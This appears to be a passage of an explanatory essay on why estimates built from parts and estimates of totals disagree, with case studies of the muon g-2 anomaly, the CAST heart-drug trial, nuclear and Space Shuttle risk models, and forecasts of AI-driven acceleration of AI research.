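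Comparing siblings could help settle this. Siblings share half their varying DNA on average, but by chance some pairs share a few percentage points more than others. Researchers can test whether those pairs are also more alike. This test isn't affected by any special treatment of identical twins, and parents' genes can't bias it in the same way. Because the differences in sharing are so small, a precise answer requires very many sibling pairs.

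### The muon's magnetism

The muon is a particle like the electron but about 200 times heavier, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called g describes the magnet's strength. It would be exactly 2 if the muon were alone, but particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon raise g by about 0.1%. Physicists study this fractional excess, a = (g − 2)/2.

Experimenters measure the excess by sending muons around a magnetic ring and timing how fast the direction of their magnetism drifts away from their direction of travel. The result is aggregate evidence, because it includes the effect of every particle, even undiscovered ones. Theorists calculate the excess by adding up the contributions of the known forces. If the measured excess is larger than this sum, an unknown particle may be responsible.

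For several years, the measured value did seem to be higher than the predicted one. In *Muon g-2*, Davies (2025) compares the 2020 theoretical prediction with the 2023 experimental average, which was higher by more than five times the standard error. A gap that large would normally count as a discovery. The table compares those values with the ones in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), a consensus report by more than 100 physicists. All figures are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

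| | Earlier values | 2025 values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electromagnetism | 116,584,719 | 116,584,719 |
| Weak force | 154 | 154 |
| Strong force, main contribution | 6,931 ± 40 | 7,132 ± 61 |
| Strong force, other contributions | 6 | 28 |
| Total prediction | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| Experiment | 116,592,059 ± 22 | 116,592,072 ± 15 |
| Experiment minus prediction | 249 ± 48 | 38 ± 63 |

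The strong force, which holds quarks together, contributes only about 0.006% of the total but almost all of the theoretical uncertainty. Its main contribution is hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which particles made of quarks briefly appear around the muon. Recalculating this contribution raised the prediction by 201, and smaller revisions to the theory added 22. The final experimental result was about 12 higher than the earlier one, which left a gap of 38, down from 249. The conflict went away mainly because the gap shrank. The uncertainty also grew, but a gap of 249 would still be about four times the new standard error.

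### Two ways to calculate one contribution

The lower figure, 6,931, came from collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, positrons. Some of these collisions produce particles made of quarks, and how often this happens at each energy determines the contribution:

contribution ∝ ∫ K(s) R(s) / s² ds

Here s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) measures how often the collisions produce such particles, and K(s) is a known weight. Dividing by s² makes low energies matter most. Pairs of particles called pions account for about 73% of the result.

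The higher figure, 7,132, came from lattice calculations, which work out how quarks behave from the basic equations of the strong force. A computer represents space and time as a grid of points, and physicists repeat the calculation on finer grids to estimate what the result would be without a grid. The calculations need a few measured inputs, such as particle masses, but they don't use the collision rates.

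In 2020, the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration completed the first lattice calculation precise enough to compete with the collision data. It was only about two standard errors higher than the collision-based figure, too small a difference to settle anything. Lattice results are least certain for effects over long times, so physicists looked for a quantity that both methods could determine more precisely. The collision data can be converted into the function of time, G(t), that lattice calculations use:

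G(t) = (1/12π²) ∫ E² R(E²) e^(−Et) dE

Both methods can then estimate the contribution from a limited window of time. In a middle window, lattice groups that represent quarks in several ways agree to within about 1%. For the largest part of that window's contribution, Davies reports that a 2024 lattice result differs from the older collision data by 3.7%, or about six standard errors.

The comparison made the disagreement much clearer and helped locate it. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, point out that the middle window gives extra weight to energies near the rho resonance, where collisions produce many pairs of pions. The collision experiments disagree most with each other at these same energies.

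### The collision data still conflict

In 2023, the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk reported more pion pairs than earlier experiments had. Its results at the rho resonance differ from those of KLOE, an Italian experiment, by more than five standard errors where the gap is largest, according to *New precise measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026). If physicists replace the older pion data with the CMD-3 data, the conflict with the lattice calculations in the middle window disappears.

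If physicists kept CMD-3 and discarded the other data sets because CMD-3 agrees with the lattice result, the data could no longer serve as a check on that result. Aliberti and colleagues report that a panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team in a series of seminars and found no mistakes. They also found no scientific grounds for rejecting any of the other data sets. The conflict was too large for a meaningful average, so they gave no collision-based figure and used only lattice results for the main contribution.

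The lattice result therefore removed most of the gap without using the collision data, but it doesn't explain why careful experiments counted different numbers of pions. At least one of those experiments must have a larger error than it reported.

A possible cause is the extra light (photons) that colliding particles give off, which experimenters have to correct for. *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simulation program that experiments such as KLOE rely on heavily. In the most common case, the program predicts about 25% more extra photons close to the beam than the BaBar experiment in California observed, and it leaves out events with two extra photons. The BaBar team says its own analysis is barely affected because it accepts events with or without extra photons. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from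 a competing experiment, and nobody has yet shown that it accounts for the difference.

Lees and colleagues also remeasured the pion pairs. In their 2009 analysis, they had identified each particle as a pion or a muon from the signals it left in the detector, which was one of the largest sources of uncertainty. This time they estimated the mix of pions and muons statistically, using the different angles at which the two tend to come out. In the units of the table, the new analysis gives a pion-pair contribution of 5,259 ± 52 over the energies they studied. Combining this with the 2009 data gives 5,178 ± 41. The new result is higher than the old one, so it moves the collision-based total towards the lattice figure.

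In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in a smaller contribution. Their lattice result differs by 4.6 standard errors from estimates that use collision data without CMD-3. Both contributions depend on the same behaviour of quarks, so it is better to treat the two conflicts as one disagreement than to count the second as separate evidence against the older data.

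An unknown particle could still have an effect smaller than the remaining uncertainty. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, say that the prediction has to become four times more precise before physicists can make full use of the experiment. Stokes and colleagues have already reduced the uncertainty by combining lattice results with collision data from a low-energy region where the experiments agree, and their prediction is within half a standard error of the measured value. *Muon magnetic anomaly* (2025) describes a third way to determine the disputed contribution. MUonE, a new experiment at CERN, is intended to measure it from how muons scatter off electrons.

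### How to investigate a gap

The methods that worked in these cases form a fairly general procedure, which starts with defining the quantity the same way on both sides. If twin studies include interactions between genes and a sum over DNA variants doesn't, their estimates can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. A methane budget similarly needs one definition of a wetland.

A sensible next step is to look at the part with the largest uncertainty. In the 2020 muon prediction, the standard error was 40 for the main strong-force contribution and 43 for the total. Variances add when errors are independent, so this part accounted for 40²/43², or 87%, of the total variance.

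The stated uncertainty helped locate the problem but understated its size, since the contribution eventually moved by five times its standard error. The rule can also fail if someone has badly underestimated an uncertainty. For example, an analyst who trusted the narrow range of the methane inversions would look only at wetlands, not at hydroxyl.

The next step is to measure the suspect part in a way that doesn't share the original method's errors. Repeating a measurement more carefully is less informative than it seems. For example, the muon experiment at Fermilab agreed with an earlier one at Brookhaven, but it reused Brookhaven's storage ring and held muons at the same energy. Fermilab also made many improvements to the detectors and the magnetic field (Gorringe, 2026), so the agreement is still strong evidence. A planned experiment in Japan will be a stronger check, because it will use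 slower muons in a much smaller ring and won't need electric fields to keep them on course.

Researchers should also hide the answer from themselves until they have finished the analysis. People tend to stop looking for mistakes once a result seems right, which pulls new results towards what they expect. For its 2024 lattice calculation, Stokes and colleagues' group multiplied the relevant data by unknown random numbers and removed them only when the paper was almost complete. At BaBar, Lees and colleagues used six hidden factors, split among three people so that nobody knew them all. Each factor changed a correction by up to several per cent. A 3% shift in the pion contribution is about 158 in the table's units, so the analysts couldn't have told which side of a 201-unit dispute their result would support.

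They removed the factors for the muons first and compared the result with a well-tested theory, then did the same for the pions. This gave them a chance to catch an error before seeing the main result. However, they had already seen preliminary results in 2025, and then hid the factors again while they improved the analysis. The second round of blinding probably gave less protection than the first, because they roughly knew the earlier answer.

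A methane budget would be hard to blind in this way, since everyone knows that the bottom-up sum is higher than the total. Researchers may therefore search harder for double counting than for missing sources. Suppose an inventory counts 60 million tonnes twice and leaves out another 60 million, so that its total is correct. Fixing only the double counting would make the total wrong. If nobody finds either error, the budget closes despite both. Closure is therefore better evidence that the sum is right than that any particular part is.

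Finally, neither the total nor the sum of the parts should be presumed correct. If the stated errors in the muon comparison had been right and normally distributed, a gap as large as 249 would occur by chance about once in five million times. As with other tiny calculated probabilities, the chance of a mistake mattered far more, especially because the collision experiments already disagreed with each other. The gap was strong evidence that something was wrong, but much weaker evidence for a new particle.

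## How do medicine and engineering judge mechanisms against outcomes?

Physicists could leave the muon dispute open for years while they collected better data, but doctors and engineers often have to act before there are many outcomes to count. They can reason from how a heart or a rocket works, though the two professions have different rules about how far to trust that reasoning.

### A drug that did its job and killed patients

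Some heart-attack survivors have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people have a higher risk of sudden death. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. If the beats caused the deaths, the drugs should have saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients by March 1989, and one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. For the main comparison, the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died 2.5 times as often as those on a placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped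 that part of the trial.

The final analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

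The case for the drugs had two steps: the drugs suppress the beats, and the beats cause deaths. The investigators had checked the first step in every patient. The second rested on a correlation, which could have arisen because a badly damaged heart produces both extra beats and sudden death. Even if the second step was right, the drugs could still kill in some other way:

total effect = effect through the extra beats + effect through everything else

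If suppressing the beats did save one patient in 100, the drugs must have killed about six in 100 in other ways, which the mechanistic argument did not cover.

Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in the two groups, so doctors could not have detected the danger from milder problems either. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected one or two deaths with the drugs and about one without them, a difference nobody could notice without a comparison group.

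In 1991 the investigators said the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, this can block the signal in some places and let it circle back through others, which sets off a dangerous rhythm. Most of the patients had joined the trial within a month of a heart attack, and over a third of those on the drugs had received no treatment to restore the blood supply.

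If this explanation is right, patients whose hearts have a good blood supply should be in less danger from the drugs. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied the trial's result too widely. The evidence is mixed. In a Mayo Clinic series of 348 people on flecainide, ten-year survival was similar with and without obstructed arteries. But the series included only people who had taken the drug for at least a year, so it would have missed most deaths like those in the trial. In a larger group from Emory University, patients with obstructed arteries did worse on flecainide and similar drugs than on an alternative, sotalol. Karakasis and colleagues say that such data can suggest hypotheses but shouldn't change practice yet. That seems right, since a plausible mechanism and some encouraging correlations also supported using the drugs before the trial.

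### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that medicine needs both kinds of evidence. As Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, restates their thesis, establishing that A causes B normally requires establishing two things. The first is that A and B are correlated once we allow for confounders, which are other factors, C, that might be linked to both. In symbols, for at least some values of C,

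P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | not A, C)

The second is that some mechanism connects A to B and can account for the correlation. Researchers have to show that a mechanism exists but don't have to know its details. The word "normally" allows for cases such as a blood clot caused by a failure to treat, where no physical process leads from the missing treatment to the clot.

The argument for the thesis is that a correlation can have many explanations besides causation. For example, coeliac disease and HIV both became more common over the same period for unrelated reasons. Williamson's main example is mobile phones. Two large studies found a correlation between heavy phone use and certain cancers, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak. The agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and concluded that causation was neither established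 nor ruled out.

The best-known objection is based on the case of smoking. In 1962, Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, mainly from studies of who got the disease, long before anyone knew how smoke causes it. The philosopher Donald Gillies has therefore proposed a weaker thesis, that the mechanism only has to be plausible given what we already know. Defenders of the original thesis can reply that the studies of smokers were enough to show that some mechanism existed.

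The arrhythmia trial raises the same issue, because it convinced doctors that the drugs were killing patients while the mechanism was unknown. Williamson accepts that randomised trials can provide evidence of a mechanism, so he could say that this trial showed that one existed without identifying it. That would be consistent with the thesis, but the second requirement would then add little when a good trial is available. It matters more when the only data are observational, as with mobile phones.

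Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the thesis is ambiguous. Evidence *about* a mechanism can come from any source, including a trial, but mechanistic *types* of evidence come from methods such as laboratory experiments. People also disagree about how much of the mechanism they need to know. She supports two weaker versions of the thesis and rejects the stronger ones.

The bodies that grade medical evidence mostly give mechanisms little weight. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts "mechanism-based reasoning" at its lowest level. According to Williamson, GRADE, a widely used grading system, tends to overlook evidence of mechanisms from outside clinical studies. One hierarchy used for training places animal and laboratory research below opinions.

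The arrhythmia trial is a good reason for this caution, because the mechanistic argument was wrong even about the direction of the effect. But ranking evidence by type of study puts a well-tested mechanism on the same level as a guess. It also doesn't help with patients unlike those in the trial. To decide whether a result from people with recent heart attacks applies to someone with a healthy blood supply, doctors need some idea of what killed the people in the trial.

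### Accident sequences and shared causes

Engineers rely on mechanisms much more than doctors do, because they can't run randomized trials of nuclear reactors. They combine fault trees, like those for the feedwater pumps, with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works.

Suppose a reactor loses its main water supply once every ten years on average. Either of two backup pumps can then cool it, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, operators try an emergency procedure, which fails 1 time in 10. A fault tree gives the chance that both pumps fail, and the event tree multiplies along the branch that ends in core damage, meaning overheated and damaged fuel:

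0.1 per year × (0.01 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.000001 per year

That is one accident in a million years, if the pumps fail independently. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables every pump at once, such as dirty water or the same mistake in maintenance. The chance that the pumps all fail is then

(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059

and core damage becomes about six times as likely, or once in 170,000 years. The effect on the value of a third pump is larger still:

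| Chance that all pumps fail | Two pumps | Three pumps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% of failures shared | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |

A third pump would make the system 100 times safer if the pumps failed independently, but it barely helps when they share causes of failure, much as the fourth train barely helped in the real feedwater systems. Making the two pumps less alike would be better, for example by driving one with steam and the other with electricity.

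The 5% is hard to measure. In this example, a shared failure happens once in 2,000 demands, so a plant that tested its pumps every month would have one about every 167 years on average. Analysts have to pool records from many plants and then judge whether a failure at one plant could happen at another.

### What NASA believed about the Space Shuttle

When the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, NASA had no full calculation of this kind. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reports that NASA's former head of reliability said "statistics don't count for anything". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted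 that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successful flights before the accident were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight. A run of 24 successes was almost certain at that risk, but it also had a 79% chance if the risk was 1 in 100, so the likelihood ratio in the managers' favour was only about 1.3.

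Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might get the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", but the need to keep a crew safe is not evidence that the vehicle is safe.

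There were also direct warnings on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant the engineers didn't understand the joint. Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data, and some of the data lay up to twice as high as the curve. That scatter alone would have made erosion twice as deep as predicted unsurprising.

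Feynman allowed for unknown faults when he estimated the risk of a main engine failing. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so surprises alone add a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine, and known but unsolved problems add more. The manufacturer's engineers had estimated the total risk at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300.

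NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39% if each flight has a 1 in 100 risk of loss, and about one in a million if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

### How much a good calculation would have missed

After the *Challenger* accident, the National Research Council urged NASA to use probabilistic risk assessment, according to *Space Shuttle*, a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. NASA eventually built a full risk model from the Shuttle's parts, and Hamlin (2011) used it in *Shuttle Risk Progression* to estimate the risk at each stage of the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. A newspaper report relayed by collectSPACE gives 1 in 10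 for the flights just before and including *Challenger*. The figure had fallen to 1 in 90 by one of the last flights (Orr, 2015).

So the engineers had probably been too optimistic as well. But the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model behind these figures, so the accidents aren't independent confirmation of it.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It fell in steps, when an accident showed engineers what the main dangers were. Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimated risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam insulation to the fuel tank, because more debris then hit the Shuttle.

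Benjamin and colleagues then excluded what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to see what a careful study would have found beforehand. They concluded that the true risk before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what such a study would have estimated. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the study would have estimated about 1 in 50. That is a serious error, but much smaller than that of the managers, whose figure was too low by a factor of 10,000.

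They suggest correcting for this in advance:

total risk = calculated risk × (1 + margin)

The recommended margin is about 1 for a new system with familiar technology and little time pressure, about 4 for one like the Shuttle, and up to 9 for one developed in extreme haste, like the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets. After 125 or more flights, the margin can be zero if the failure rate has levelled off. A margin of 4 adds four times the calculated risk, so a calculated risk of 1 in 200 becomes 1 in 40.

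The margins are rough because they come from a handful of programmes, mostly for rockets. Multiplying by them also does little to extremely small estimates, since ten times one in a billion is still only one in 100 million. The model-error formula is better suited to those estimates because it adds a separate risk for the case where the argument is wrong.

### Learning from reactors that did not melt

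Nuclear regulators keep correcting their risk models with operating experience. Suppose the industry's record for a type of pump is equivalent to 2 failures in 200 demands, and one plant then has 3 failures in 100. A simple Bayesian update pools these into 5 failures in 300, or 1.7%. If 5% of failures have a shared cause that disables both of the plant's pumps, the chance of losing both rises from 0.06% to 0.11%. Analysts put the new figure into the fault tree, and the estimated risk of core damage nearly doubles, even though no core has been damaged.

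They can learn even more from a near miss. Suppose the main water supply fails and one pump doesn't start, but the other works. Given the first pump's failure, the second had a 5.9% chance of failing too (0.00059 / 0.01), and the operators' procedure had a 10% chance of failing. The chance of core damage was therefore about 0.6%, or 1 in 170, which is as much risk as the model assigns to 1,000 years of normal operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme makes this kind of calculation for real incidents at American plants.

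Regulators can also test the model against near misses. Across 100 reactors like this one, the main supply should fail together with at least one pump about once every five years. If that happened twice a year, regulators would know well before an accident that the model was wrong.

This works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes, and if the analyst recognises an incident as a near miss. An analyst would count the clams in the feedwater system as a near miss only if their event tree included fouled water. NASA managers saw the eroded O-rings and took them as proof of a safety margin. In the arrhythmia trial, there was no increase in non-fatal problems to notice.

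### Which meltdowns count?

The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full parts-based study of reactor accidents, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Benjamin and colleagues compare this estimate with three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate.

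They also show how much the answer depends on which accidents are counted. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which gives a rate of one in 2,000, or ten times the prediction. But stopping a count soon after an accident makes the rate look higher than it is. The study had also left out the causes of Three Mile Island, where the instruments didn't show the operators what was happening, and Chernobyl, where operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Without those two, only Fukushima is counted and the rate is one in 15,000, close to the prediction.

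Other ways of counting are just as defensible. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five in 15,000, or one in 3,000. The study was also about American reactors, and Three Mile Island was the only one of these accidents in the United States.

These counts are useful for different questions. Leaving out Chernobyl because nobody had modelled its cause is reasonable when checking whether the study got the modelled risks right, but makes no sense when estimating how often reactors melt down for any reason. The reactor's different design is a better reason to leave it out, but that exclusion also removes most of the experience needed to test the prediction.

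Even if the study's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The record suggests that the study was too optimistic, but there have been too few accidents to tell by how much.

### What a mechanism may decide

In medicine, a good mechanism mainly justifies running a trial. Investigators could hardly have asked heart patients to take the drugs without some reason to expect a benefit. A mechanism can also set the prior, as weak evidence for one did for mobile phones and cancer, but a good trial outweighs it. Doctors can follow this rule because the heart drug trial needed only about 1,500 patients and ten months. The laboratory trial of novices with AI models took the same approach.

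Nuclear engineers can't run a new reactor for 20,000 years before licensing it, so they base the final figure on a mechanistic calculation. Models of AI misuse that multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack rely on calculation for a similar reason, but the engineers' figures draw on thousands of recorded pump failures and near misses. When there is little such data, as with a first flight or a new design, the calculated figure needs a margin like the one Benjamin and colleagues propose.

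Engineers often say such a model is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating total risk. In the two-pump example, it shows that shared causes account for 85% of the chance that both pumps fail, so the plant's owner knows what to fix. But risks missing from the model distort these priorities too. If the true risk before *Challenger* was five times what a careful study would have found, four-fifths of it lay in dangers the study would have missed or underrated, so NASA could have followed the study's priorities perfectly and still left most of the risk in place.

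## Why do trends and causal models of AI progress disagree?

People who model the causes of AI progress have far less data than nuclear engineers do. They have a few years of figures from a handful of companies, which keep many of the most important figures secret. Their models use inputs such as compute, algorithms and research labour, and AI systems now supply some of that labour. One causal forecast is now old enough to show how much a single wrong input can matter.

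### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained anything comparable, so she first used biology to estimate how much compute the training would take. She based one estimate on the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, another on all the computation in the brains of our evolutionary ancestors, and others on a neural network of roughly the brain's size. The lifetime and evolution figures differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷, so she spread her probability over a very wide range.

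Cotra then used three trends to estimate when the compute would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, spending on the largest training run would double about every two years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Her median date was around 2050.

A simplified calculation shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose the training needs ten billion times as much compute as the largest run of 2020, which is about 33 doublings. Cotra's three trends supply roughly 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 doublings a year, which would close the gap in about 26 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, or 1.6 doublings a year.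 With the other two trends unchanged, the gap would close in 13 years.

Cotra had only one published measurement to work from at the time, a halving every 16 months in image recognition, and she expected slower progress on tasks that researchers couldn't test so easily. Even the 16-month figure would have given about 20 years in this example. The rate of progress is still very uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold progress a year for the whole training process.

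In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She changed several assumptions, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Some readers suspect that forecasters choose among defensible inputs until the date sounds reasonable. That is hard to test, and the poor data on algorithms explain much of the error without it. But when several adjustments can each move the date by years, the author has a lot of room, even with the best intentions. (AI of the kind Cotra described has not arrived, so her date could still turn out right even though one of her rates was too slow.)

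### Starting from current trends

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines a trend with a causal model. Its 2026 forecasts start from current data on METR's time horizon, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. The group extends the horizon trend to the point where AI could do an AI company's coding, then models how much faster research would go after that.

One advantage of extrapolating the time horizon is that the forecast changes less if the estimate of the necessary horizon is wrong. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the time horizon now doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if the necessary horizon turns out to be ten times longer than expected, the forecast date moves back by 13 months. In the example based on Cotra's trends, needing ten times as much compute moves the date back by two and a half years. However, the time-horizon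 forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the horizon measuring the kind of work that AI companies do.

Revenue is a useful check because customers have no reason to pay for benchmark scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if no company's growth does, because OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total is rising.

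Suppose one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has risen. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it makes up most of the total. If it can, industry revenue really will be growing faster than before.

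### How much of the work does Claude do?

The current dispute is about whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Most of the component evidence comes from Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

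Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but no company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so Claude did not save that much time.

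In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, informal polls on the company's Slack gave figures as high as 12 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

People are not good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was of little use as evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions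 were coarse and poorly framed. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

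To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude models investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, that error could affect both stages.

A rise from 1% to 26% may also look more abrupt than the underlying change was. Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, and Claude leads every task above a fixed threshold. Moving the whole curve up by 1.7 standard deviations would raise the share above the threshold from 1% to 26%. A second move of the same size would raise it to 85%, and a third to nearly 100%. The rise is evidence of automation, but its speed depends partly on where the threshold is.

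Choosing what to work on remains harder for Claude than doing the work. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models to suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This shows improvement between models, but it can't show that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

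### Amdahl's law

Even an accurate figure for coding would not give the speed of research as a whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 80% of the work fourfold, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5 times. The 20% that AI doesn't help with then takes half of the time. If AI did the other 80% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only five times.

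Anthropic has run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The agents spend about 80% of each session waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and the share of sessions spent on setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents do about 1.2 hours of work for each hour an employee works.

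Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which doesn't fit the eightfold rise in code. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding took no time, they could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. They could write eight times as much only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of their time.

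Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses this problem while trying to estimate from the code figures how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One possible explanation is that coding can partly replace other work, for example when a team builds five versions of something instead of debating which to build. Another is that the extra code is worth less, since a team may test many more ideas but find good ones only about as often as before. Both are probably true to some extent, and we can't tell from the amount of code which matters more.

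Studies of other developers suggest that much of the extra activity never reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A study by He and colleagues also found that developers' activity rose more than their finished output. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why downloads didn't rise to match. Downloads may depend more on how much software people want than on how fast developers can write it.

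### How fast are the models improving?

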